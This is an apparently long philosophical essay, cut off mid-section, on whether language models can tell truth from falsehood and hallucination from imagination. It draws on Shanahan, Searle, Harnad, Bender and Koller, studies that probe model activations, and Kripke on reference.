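# Can language models represent the difference between truth and falsehood, and between hallucination and imagination?

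## What is said to be beyond a language model?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and they answer questions mostly with sentences that look like statements of fact. Many of these sentences are true and some are false, and the false ones can be just as fluent. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the difference between true and false exists in any sense for the model, or only for the people who read its answers. A model sometimes makes things up by mistake and sometimes because a user asked for a story, and they also disagree about whether anything in the model separates the two.

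In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, makes the sceptical case with three prompts. Given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". It will probably follow "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". A human reader sees that these completions relate to truth in different ways. Armstrong's walk is a fact about the physical world, Frodo's return is a fact about an imaginary world, and the only fact at issue in the nursery rhyme is that it contains those words. Shanahan holds that these differences are "invisible" at the level of what the model does, because in all three cases it predicts which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of a vast body of human text.

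### How a language model predicts text

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Shanahan's later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), defines the bare model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every possible next token. For the Moon prompt, a good model might give "Neil" a probability of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over many thousands of other tokens. A surrounding program builds a whole answer by repeatedly picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. A chatbot adds an outer loop that alternates between the user's messages and the replies.

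A language model computes its output from its input using only arithmetic. It turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the lists through dozens of layers. Each layer recomputes the lists, mixing in information from earlier tokens. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and they vary with the text. The model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how each layer computes, stay the same while it runs. Researchers who want to know whether a model represents some property usually look for it in the activations, for instance with a probe, a simple classifier meant to predict the property from them.

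The parameters start out random. In pre-training, engineers run the model over trillions of tokens of existing text and penalize each prediction based on the probability p that the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is usually −log p, which is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. An algorithm then slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.

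This score does not depend on whether the text is true. If the training text contains a false sentence, the model does best by predicting the false sentence. *Truthful AI* (2021) concluded that such training teaches a system to imitate what people would write in a given context. The system is then somewhat truthful by default, but it is also liable to repeat falsehoods that people find plausible.

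In post-training, engineers train the model further on sample dialogues, on people's ratings of its answers, and on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as doing a calculation or writing code that passes tests. Shanahan thought that training on ratings changed little. Suppose a made-up politician, Boris Frump, divides the public, and raters prefer neutral answers. The model will now complete "Boris Frump is a" with something bland, but in Shanahan's view the question is only slightly different: which likely words would the raters approve of? This description fits training on checked answers less well, because a program that runs the code rewards code that works, whether or not a rater would have liked it. Still, the checker is outside the model and affects it only by changing its parameters.

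### Shanahan's argument

Shanahan's case against the bare model runs roughly as follows.

1. The bare model computes which words are likely to follow which.
2. Some of the word sequences it predicts have the form of statements. Their special relation to truth is apparent only to the people who ask the questions or who wrote the training text.
3. The model has no access to an external reality against which its words might be measured. It also lacks any other outside standard, such as agreement with other speakers.
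4. So the mechanisms inside the model, whatever they are, cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth of the sequences it predicts.

He supports the early steps with an example. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The difference is clearer with a nursery rhyme. A model may "know" that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but there is no such thing as knowing *that* twinkle twinkle little. These examples show that the two kinds of knowledge are different, but not that a system with the first kind must lack the second.

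The three prompts have a similar limit. They show that the task is the same each time, but there can be very different ways of doing the same task. Students tick boxes in multiple-choice exams in both history and arithmetic, but that doesn't mean they work out the answers in the same way. Shanahan anticipated this reply, writing that perhaps a network that learns to predict text well enough discovers internal mechanisms that deserve names like "knowledge". His answer is the step from 3 to 4, so his argument depends mostly on that step.

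Whether step 4 follows from step 3 depends on what "sensitive" means. If a mechanism is sensitive to truth only when the world can correct it, step 4 follows almost immediately. If it is enough that the activations differ reliably between true and false statements, step 4 is a prediction about what researchers will find inside models, and step 3 supports it much less. The people who wrote the training text had access to the world, so the text may contain information about which statements are true. Shanahan himself grants that a model "encodes" knowledge as an encyclopedia does, and denies only that an encyclopedia knows or believes anything.

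Shanahan also confines his argument to the bare model. He says that it at least makes sense to talk about the beliefs of a simple question-answering system built around one, though he still thinks it has none. When *Communications of the ACM* published *Talking about Large Language Models* in 2024, he added that consulting outside sources does give such a system a form of access to an external reality. The later note points out that nobody can tell a simple chatbot to go over to a pot and see whether it is full of water. For Shanahan, the word "belief" originally belongs to situations where one can find things out in this way. He thinks the word becomes steadily less misleading as a system gains images, web search, the ability to run code, or a robot body. Even then, he warns that a model that labels a photograph "dog" may be responding to a kennel in the picture rather than to the dog.

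The assistants of 2026 search the web, run code and read images, so they are well above his simple chatbot on this ladder. His 2022 argument applies directly only to the language model at their core. He was concerned with when words like "belief" suit a system and when they mislead. In the 2024 note, he also says he did not mean that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor in some deep metaphysical sense.

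Other writers do not limit their claims in this way. According to *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), "truth or accuracy are not relevant criteria for the responses" of applications like ChatGPT, and a language model strictly speaking cannot make mistakes, since it only reproduces relations between words. But even if training does not reward truth, readers can still judge whether the output is true. A chatbot that places Burundi north of Rwanda has given a wrong answer, whatever process produced it. The open question is whether anything inside the system differs when an answer is wrong.

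### Propositions and truth

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses. "Burundi is south of Rwanda" and its French translation are two sentences that express the same proposition, which one person can believe and another doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* defines propositions as the shareable objects of attitudes such as belief, and as the primary bearers of truth and falsity. A proposition's truth value is whether it is true or false. The notion comes from the logician Gottlob Frege, who, according to the encyclopedia's *Truth Values*, took truth values to be two special objects, the True and the False.

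A proposition's truth value differs from its truth condition, which is how things would have to be for the proposition to be true. Most people understand the truth condition of "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even", but nobody knows its truth value.

Philosophers disagree about what truth is. The main positions, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006), fit in a line each:

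- Correspondence: a belief is true if and only if it corresponds to a fact.
- Coherence: a belief is true if and only if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs.
- Deflationism: there is nothing more to truth than the pattern "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white", repeated for every sentence.

Coherence as a standard of truth requires beliefs with content, and whether a language model has any is part of the dispute. It still looks like the easiest standard for a system trained only on text to meet, because it concerns how beliefs relate to one another.

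Shanahan's prompts differ in whether they state something and whether it is true. The Armstrong sentence expresses a true proposition about the world. "Frodo returned to the Shire" is not true of the actual world, though "In Tolkien's novel, Frodo returned to the Shire" is. "Twinkle twinkle little star" states nothing, so it has no truth value.

### Hallucination, confabulation and imagination

The Frodo case also involves the distinction between hallucination and imagination, because a sentence that is false of the real world may be either a mistake or what the user wanted.

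Researchers call the mistakes hallucinations. According to *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), the word comes from a Latin verb for wandering in the mind, and nineteenth-century psychiatrists narrowed it to false perceptions without an external stimulus. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how its meaning changed in AI. In machine translation, it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. In summarisation, it covered anything the source did not support, even if true. It is now used broadly for fluent content that is factually wrong.

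Liu and colleagues use Sherlock Holmes to show how researchers can disagree about what counts as a hallucination. A passage states that Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one who works on general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues propose that every test specify three things: a reference world, which determines what counts as true for the task; what the model can see of that world; and which source takes priority when sources conflict. An output is then a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. The definition excludes claims whose truth value is unknown, so an unsupported guess that nobody can check does not count. It also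 leaves the choice of world to whoever designs the test, which will suit a sceptic. Experiments can address the separate question of whether the model keeps track of which world a question concerns.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, so that "I'm not sure, but maybe Burundi" would not count even if it were wrong. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 said they had done so. Most of this usage fits a definition of hallucination as false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact.

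Some writers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination". It is a clinical term for the false accounts that some patients with brain damage give to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) notes that the term has the advantage of not implying that a model has sensory experiences. Models resemble these patients in their observable behaviour, as both fill gaps and tend towards a coherent story, but *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* stresses that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different.

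"Hallucination" is a safer general term than "confabulation", which has conflicting technical uses. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a confabulation is an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues instead use the word for errors that persist through every rewording and setting they try, a sign that the model lacks the knowledge or can't access it. They would class the sotorasib error as a "semantic illusion", because the model sometimes answers correctly. The term comes from the mistake people make when they answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know it was Noah.

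Imagination is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) describes Neil Van Leeuwen's influential distinction between two meanings of the word. If we say someone imagines that King's College is on fire, we may be describing her attitude, meaning that she treats the fire as fictional and does not believe in it, or we may mean that she has a mental image of the flames. The two often occur together, but someone who reads a news alert about the fire may picture it and also believe it is happening. It is unclear what a mental image would be in a system that takes in only text, but the attitude is the relevant meaning when comparing imagination with hallucination.

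One proposed difference between that attitude and belief is that belief aims at truth and imagining does not. Another is that the two have different effects. Someone who merely imagines that his trousers are on fire doesn't reach for water, as he would if he believed it. In an experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie, children at a pretend tea party saw one of the empty cups tipped over, then treated that cup as empty and the others as full. Children thus draw orderly inferences within a pretence, but they don't expect the spilt "tea" to wet the real table. The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler calls this containment quarantining.

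According to the second answer, believing and imagining differ in how a mind uses a content, which can be the same in both. This applies to models too. Suppose a model says that the capital of Freedonia, a country invented for the 1933 Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, is "Freedstadt". If it is answering a geography question, it is hallucinating. If a user has asked for a sequel to the film, the same sentence is invention that the request allows. These cases differ in the request and in the reader's expectations. They also differ in the model only if it handles the sentence differently in each case, in a way related to whether the sentence is true.

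### Three ways to lack truth

"Language models cannot represent truth" can mean several things, and Shanahan's paper has sentences that suit more than one of them.

The claim can mean that a model cannot tell true statements from false ones, in the sense that nothing in its activations or answers differs reliably between them. His remark that the inner mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth is easiest to read this way. On this reading, the claim is empirical, and experiments with probes provide direct evidence about it.

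It can also mean that a model's sentences are not about the world. If "Burundi" in a model's output refers to nothing, then the sentence, taken as the model's own, expresses no proposition about Burundi and has a truth value only because readers supply one. The problem is then one of meaning, because the usual theories of truth all apply to things that already have meaning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Shanahan's talk of having no access to external reality can be read this way, although he says in a footnote that he takes no particular stand on meaning. In the best-known argument for this view, an octopus taps an undersea cable and learns the patterns of English without ever seeing what the messages describe.

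Or it can mean that a model lacks the concept of truth. Having the concept requires more than sorting sentences correctly. One must also understand what it is for a sentence to be true and how that bears on asserting it. For example, one should withdraw a claim that turns out to be false, and a claim can be true even if nobody believes it. Shanahan writes that the model has "no notion of truth or falsehood, properly speaking", because it cannot use such notions as people do. He adds that even a simple chatbot cannot fully take part in the human "language game of truth". The phrase comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) explains that, in this philosophy, an utterance counts as a move only within a shared practice, which also supplies the standards of correctness.

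Human cases show that someone can lack the ability to tell true from false, the ability to say something about the world, or the concept of truth, while having the other two. An adult understands the sentence "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even", which is about the galaxy, and she has the concept of truth, but she cannot tell whether the sentence is true. If she knew no Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, but studied thousands of Kinyarwanda sentences that a teacher had marked true or false, she might become good at sorting new ones by their patterns alone. She would then be telling true from false, and she would have the concept of truth from her own language, but if she copied out a sentence from the "true" pile, she would not be saying anything about Rwanda. A small child says "cup empty" when the cup is empty, means the cup, and shakes his head when someone gets it wrong,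 before he has any idea of truth as something that statements have or lack.

In the first two cases, the failure is limited. The adult fails on one question about the stars, and the learner lacks meaning in one language but can think in another. If a speaker did no better than chance on every subject, it would be hard to say what made her words mean anything, and a sorter with no meaningful language at all could hardly have the concept of truth. So the three claims are distinct, but proving the most sweeping version of one might also prove another. This is especially true of the claim about meaning. A system whose words were about nothing could still sort sentences that *people* count as true from those they count as false, but it would have nothing of its own to be right or wrong about.

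## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

People who think a model's sentences are not about the world mostly rely on three thought experiments: a man in a room full of Chinese writing, a dictionary that explains words only by other words, and an octopus listening in on a telegraph cable. Their inventors all wanted to show that someone can handle symbols well without meaning anything by them. But the arguments start from different premises and have different consequences for truth.

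### The Chinese Room

By 1980, computer programs could answer simple questions about stories. In one such story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a program of the kind Roger Schank built at Yale would answer no, although that isn't in the story. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story. The philosopher John Searle set out to refute them in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. He follows an English rule book to work out which characters to hand back, identifying them only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the batches contain a story and questions about it, or that he is handing back answers as good as a native speaker's.

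His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A program consists entirely of operations on symbols that depend on their shape.
2. A person could carry out any such program without understanding what the symbols mean.
3. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

A language model fits the first premise well enough, since a person with enough paper and time could do its additions and multiplications by hand. Searle concludes that computers have "only a syntax but no semantics", and that any meaning in their output is in the minds of the people who program and use them. If he is right, the answer about the hamburger is true only as the people outside read it.

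Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so the rule book must separate right answers from wrong ones. His argument therefore doesn't show that the room cannot distinguish true from false.

The best-known objection is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, so that he contained the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. His answer works only if a person must understand whatever some part of him understands, and a defender of the system can deny that. Searle replies that the part handling Chinese would know only that one squiggle follows another, but this assumes the point in dispute.

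Another objection is that a robot with a camera and arms would understand. Searle replies that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. The Chinese Room argument therefore applies to any program, and if it succeeds, a model trained on video understands no more than one trained on text.

### A dictionary with no way out

The psychologist Stevan Harnad drew a lesson about text from the room. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. You look up one string of characters, find another, look those up, and never learn what any of them means. Harnad thinks this would be difficult but possible for someone who already speaks another language, since codebreakers have managed something similar by using a first language and their knowledge of the world. He thinks it would be impossible for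 someone learning a first language. In a footnote, he adds that access to all of Chinese literature would not help such a learner, whose situation is much like that of a language model in pre-training.

The argument assumes that definitions can pass meaning on but cannot create it. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn the word "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes", and could then recognise a zebra at first sight. This works only because "horse" and "stripes" are already connected to things. Harnad argues that this connection comes from a learned ability to sort what one sees. It cannot come from further definitions, because the words in them would also need defining, and so on without end. He calls the problem of making this connection the symbol grounding problem.

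A person who had learned about 1,000 words from experience could in principle learn the rest by reading. This estimate comes from work reported in *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024), in which Harnad and his colleagues treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps to define. They then looked for the smallest set of words from which all the others could be defined. Harnad thinks ChatGPT has learned none of its words from experience, and that they are "parasitic" on the grounding, or connection to experience, of the people who wrote its training text. If he is right, a system with no grounded words has no propositions of its own that could be true or false.

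Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, argues that the symbol grounding problem doesn't arise for language models. Harnad raised it against a theory that the human mind works by manipulating symbols in an unconscious inner code, often called Mentalese. Nobody speaks Mentalese, so it is unclear how its symbols would get their meaning. But English words get their meaning from a community's norms for using them, and those norms leave patterns in text that a model can learn. Gubelmann also sees no reason to think that a neural network contains inner symbols that need grounding. Harnad's 1990 paper gives Gubelmann some support, since it exempts neural networks from the problem as long as they are not meant to be symbol systems.

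That exemption helps less than it seems to, because the networks Harnad had in mind in 1990 learned to connect names with sensory input, which a text-only model never receives. By 2024, he was applying the problem to ChatGPT, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) holds that a similar problem arises for models trained only on text. Gubelmann grants that he would have to reconsider if researchers found good reason to posit something like Mentalese inside models. He doubted that they would, partly because the models of the time were poor at systematic deduction, but models have improved a great deal since. His objection does show that Harnad's problem depends on a theory of meaning. If words get their meaning from a community's norms, individual users don't each have to connect a word to its object.

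### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) apply this reasoning to language models, arguing that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to convey. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. They also assume that words have conventional meanings, and that these must come with something like a way of testing them for truth against a model of the world. They argue that a training text, which contains only expressions, is not enough to learn how expressions relate to either what speakers convey or conventional meanings.

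In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat over an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A describes a catapult she has invented for throwing coconuts. The octopus has noticed that "coconut" and "rope" appear in sentences like those with "mango" and "nail", so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to reply to such sentences. Later, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus fails here because the task requires connecting words to actual things.

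Searle stipulates that his room performs perfectly, but Bender and Koller predict that their octopus will eventually make mistakes. That prediction has not held up. When they gave the bear question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Assistants now give sensible advice. Gubelmann explains why by adding to the story. Suppose the octopus also listens to two other islanders, who are experts at fighting bears with sticks and talk of nothing else. With enough of this extra text, it could help A without ever having seen a stick. Following Sahlgren and Carlsson, he also points out that most people couldn't help with a bear attack either, and we don't conclude that they don't understand English.

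This does not refute the claim about meaning, since good advice might still mean nothing to the octopus. Bender and Koller treat the octopus's inability to pick out a coconut from a set of objects as a sign of its ignorance. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call this an "insane standard", because competent speakers often cannot pick out what they are talking about. They have never been to the Tianzi mountains in China, but they can still write about them. In a well-known example from Saul Kripke, someone who is completely wrong about who Gödel was can still use the name to refer to him. On theories of this kind, a word refers to a thing through a history of use that leads back to it, and a model's training text might supply such a history.

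They are right that a speaker needn't be able to identify everything she talks about. But someone who couldn't recognise the Tianzi mountains has seen other mountains, whereas the octopus can't identify anything its words stand for. Harnad could accept all these examples and still insist that a speaker must be able to recognise *something*. The disagreement is over whether a complete failure differs in kind from many partial ones, which the examples don't settle.

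Cappelen and Dever also have a more aggressive reply. They take it as data that, in billions of conversations, ChatGPT has told people things, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They consider this more secure than any theory of grounding, so they conclude that ChatGPT must meet whatever conditions grounding requires. If a thought experiment about an octopus suggests otherwise, they reject the thought experiment. This reply is less convincing. Bender and Koller had already pointed out that listeners readily supply meaning themselves, and that people became attached to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. Users who supply the meaning themselves would report the same conversations whether or not ChatGPT meant anything.

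### What the octopus could learn from counting

When the octopus groups "coconut" with "mango", it relies on what linguists call the distributional hypothesis: words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Suppose someone counts how often three words appear within a few words of "drank", "cup" and "quarry" in a small collection of text:

| | drank | cup | quarry |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 8 | 10 | 0 |
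| coffee | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| granite | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Each row is a list of numbers, or vector, and can be drawn as an arrow. A standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine is about 0.99 for "tea" and "coffee" and about 0.09 for "tea" and "granite". So someone could use the counts to find that "tea" is close to "coffee" and far from "granite" without knowing what any of the words mean.

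Raw counts favour common words, so researchers often compare them with the counts expected by chance. *Pointwise mutual information* is log(P(a,b) / [P(a)P(b)]), where P(a,b) is how often two words occur together and P(a) and P(b) are how often each occurs. The table contains 45 co-occurrences. "Granite" accounts for 10 of them, "quarry" for 9, and the pair for 9. The ratio inside the logarithm is (9/45) / (10/45 × 9/45) = 4.5, so the two words occur together 4.5 times as often as they would by chance. For "granite" and "cup" the ratio is about 0.24.

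Counting neighbouring words in this way does little to separate true sentences from false ones. "Burundi is south of Rwanda" and "Burundi is north of Rwanda" differ in one word, and "north" and "south" appear near much the same words. A language model uses word order and all the earlier text, so it can pick up far more than a table of neighbouring words. But its training text, like the table, relates words only to other words.

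### Meaning as a word's role

On one view, relations among words and thoughts could be nearly enough for meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that meaning depends on reference. Many words are meaningful without it. Perpetual motion machines don't exist, but people understand the phrase. Even "postage stamp" is less tied to its referents than it seems. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, or stamps too small to see, and people would know what they were. Roughly, something is a stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter.

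According to conceptual-role theory, a concept gets its meaning from relations like these to other concepts. Another example is the equation *f* = *m* · *a*, which relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them on its own. Most people who use it could not say much about what mass ultimately is. Piantadosi and Hill infer that nobody can rule out meaning in a model from its training data or its task, and that one has to examine how its internal states relate to each other. They expect text to reveal many of the right relations, because people whose thoughts have those relations wrote it. Similarly, one can work out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements.

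They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, not as irrelevant. But reference matters a great deal for truth. "Sherlock Holmes" has a rich role, connected with detectives, Baker Street and Dr Watson, but that role doesn't make Holmes real. Whether a statement about a real detective is true depends on what he did. So conceptual-role theory can explain how a model might grasp what "postage stamp" means, but a sentence about a particular stamp still needs something to connect it to that stamp.

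### How much of the world's structure is in text?

Researchers have often used colour, which a text-only model has never seen, to test whether text carries the right relations. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the distances between early language models' vectors for colour words with distances in CIELAB, a colour space in which colours that look more different to people lie further apart. The two sets of distances corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

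In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2021), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a model could learn from a few examples to connect words to directions and colours. They gave models small grids, typed out as text and labelled with directions such as "left", then tested them on directions missing from the examples, such as "right". For colour, they paired names with the numerical codes that screens use. Small models did poorly, but the largest, GPT-3, generalised to several words it had not been shown. Piantadosi and Hill take this as a sign that the model had already learned how the concepts relate to one another, so a few examples were enough to link them to the grids and colour codes.

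Maps can also be recovered from text. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran Llama 2 models on the names of tens of thousands of places and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. For places the probe had not been trained on, the largest model's activations accounted for about 90% of the variation in their coordinates. Some training text states coordinates outright, so the model need not have inferred its map from scattered remarks about journeys and borders. The researchers also trained the probe on real coordinates, so they supplied the link between the model's map and the Earth. All these models are long out of date, so their results are only a lower bound on what can be learned from text.

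A more demanding test removes that link. If text and pictures both reflect how things in the world are related, it should be possible to match words to pictures by comparing patterns alone. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) surveys attempts to do this. Schnaus and colleagues used one model trained on images and another trained on language. Without any matched examples, they searched for the pairing of categories that best aligned distances among the pictures with distances among the words. In a small trial with ten categories, the method found up to 100% of the correct pairs. They then used it to classify the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten categories, and got 51.1% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

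A few known word-image pairs help a lot in matching new ones. In a study by Aho and colleagues, a program matched two new words to two new images using only their similarities to words and images it already knew. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83, where chance is 50%. Luo and colleagues found that word vectors matched image models trained without labels better than image models trained with human labels, so the match is unlikely to come mainly from words used in training the image models.

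Ramidi and Scharp report that Lample and colleagues aligned the word vectors of two languages without a bilingual dictionary. For English and Spanish, the resulting word-for-word translations were at least as good as those of methods trained on known translation pairs. The method connects words only with other words, so it is not what Harnad meant by learning Chinese. But text clearly contains more usable structure than his image of a dictionary as a merry-go-round of definitions suggests. *Understanding AI* (2024) goes further and concludes that models already have an elementary semantic grounding. One of its reasons is that large amounts of text somehow mirror the world.

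Ramidi and Scharp think the shared structure might come partly from the algorithms, from human brains, or from conditions on Earth. They reject the proposal by Huh and colleagues that models are converging on the underlying structure of reality. Huh and colleagues reasoned that images and text are both observations of the same events, so things that occur together in the world should occur together in each. Under ideal conditions, the tables of pointwise mutual information for images and text would then be identical. But much writing does not report observations. Dragons do not exist, yet the word "dragon" has nearly the same neighbours in English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters, just as the word is close to "serpent" and "monster". So agreement between text and pictures can show that both reflect the same way of organising things without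 showing that the things exist.

### What people blind from birth know about colour

People who have been blind from birth also learn about colour largely through language. John Locke and other empiricist philosophers thought they might memorise that marigolds are yellow, but could not really understand colour. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) asked 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people, of 20 and 35, to sort and compare animals by features such as size, shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially on everything except colour, which was the feature sighted people found easiest to put into words. If blind people had simply remembered what others told them, they should have known colour best. The blind participants' errors suggested that they inferred an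 animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is and where it lives.

A later study from Bedny's group, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), found a similar split between isolated facts and general understanding. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say "yellow" for a banana or "red" for a stop sign. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, probably share a colour, while two cars may not, and they gave similar explanations. The two groups also reasoned alike about objects invented for the experiment.

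So a person can know what colours do, and say true things about them, without having seen one. This counts against any argument that speakers must have experienced the very thing they are talking about. It is weaker evidence about language models, because blind people touch, hear and move among the objects whose colours they discuss. Harnad would say that their other senses give them more than enough grounded words to build on.

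### Borrowed meaning

In the most detailed recent reply to the optimists, *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) accept that text mirrors the world but deny that this gives a model any meaning. They argue that models get round the grounding problem without solving it. They treat a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it holds, so a proposition P is true if the actual world, *w\**, belongs to that set (*w\** ∈ P). A person with a question can consult texts or ask a model, and interpret either the texts or the model's output as propositions about the world. But people also have experience, which connects them to the world directly, while models have no equivalent and rely on the reader even to interpret their strings of words as propositions.

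They answer Piantadosi and Hill that roles are not enough, because human concepts have their roles against a background of perception, action and social practice. People can see snow, and others can ask them to justify what they say about it, while the model works only with what such people have written. Floridi and colleagues connect this to truth through the "Snow is white" pattern that deflationists rely on. A speaker who applies it moves from the quoted sentence to snow, which they say a model never does. Like Shanahan in his Burundi example, they distinguish learning what people say from learning that it is true. They think adding images doesn't help, because a digital photograph is another representation made by people.

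Much of this argument rests on the diagram of the two routes, which leaves out any link from model to world from the start. The diagram expresses their position precisely but cannot prove it to someone who thinks that training on human text is such a link. The point about photographs is also risky, since a human brain receives only nerve signals from the eye. Floridi and colleagues answer that people have real experience of the world and not just representations of it, but then what models lack is experience, and the argument is no longer about text. A model could also borrow meaning from people and still have it. They allow that someone who has never been to Paris can learn about it from Wikipedia, because she belongs to a community of people who have contact with the city. They rely on their third requirement, that speakers answer to one another for what they say, to explain why a model's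 contact through the same articles counts for nothing.

Floridi and colleagues also say that because a model lacks grounding, it cannot distinguish true claims from merely plausible ones. This does not follow from the rest of their argument. By their own account, regularities in text mirror the structure of the world. "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" conflicts with a vast number of other sentences about Paris, Berlin and the tower, and a system could detect the conflict whether or not it had any meaning of its own. Borrowed meaning might therefore be enough to tell true claims from merely plausible ones.

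### What text leaves out

Some things do seem to be missing from text altogether. Harnad holds that it feels like something to understand that the cat is on the mat, and that ChatGPT lacks this feeling as well as grounding. Reading a description of a coconut's taste doesn't let the reader taste it. Text can record that orange looks more like red than like blue, and the experiments on colour words suggest that models learn such comparisons, but text can't convey what orange looks like. Text also contains little information about the present, such as whether the pot in Shanahan's example is full right now.

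Nobody perceives the truth of a sentence the way they taste a coconut. Most people who know that Burundi is south of Rwanda learned it from a map, a book or a teacher. The sentence is true because of where the two countries are, and it would be true even if the speaker had no senses. A person blind from birth who says that ripe tomatoes are red is right for the same reason a sighted person is. So a lack of experience does not by itself put truth out of a text-only system's reach. The system can't tell what is true about the pot because the relevant fact isn't in the text, but a person in another room has the same difficulty.

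A harder problem is that text can determine how words relate to each other without determining what they stand for. A learner could build an accurate map of the world from text alone, yet have nothing outside language to show which way round the map goes. On its map, the Sun rises in the "east", Japan lies east of China, and "west" is the opposite direction. If the whole map were mirrored, these relations would stay the same. The learner would still call the same sentences true and the same ones false, and it could be right about all of them. Seeing one real sunrise would settle which direction is which, but it wouldn't change how the learner sorts sentences.

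## Can a model's sentences be about real things?

The learner with the mirrored map knows how its words relate to each other, but its words may lack reference, the relation between a word and the thing it picks out. Truth seems to require reference. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch says people can make true or false claims only because their words refer.

If a model's words refer to Burundi and Rwanda, its sentence "Burundi is north of Rwanda" is false, even if nobody reads it, because Burundi is south of Rwanda. If the words refer to nothing, the sentence makes no claim of its own, and someone who calls it a hallucination is only judging the meaning that readers give it.

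### Reference through history

Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that speakers can refer to a thing without knowing anything that singles it out. One of his examples was the logician Kurt Gödel. Many people know only one thing about Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic (roughly, that no workable set of axioms proves every truth about whole numbers). Suppose a man called Schmidt actually did the work, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and published it as his own. If a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, these people have been talking about Schmidt. Kripke thought they had plainly been talking about Gödel and were mistaken about him.

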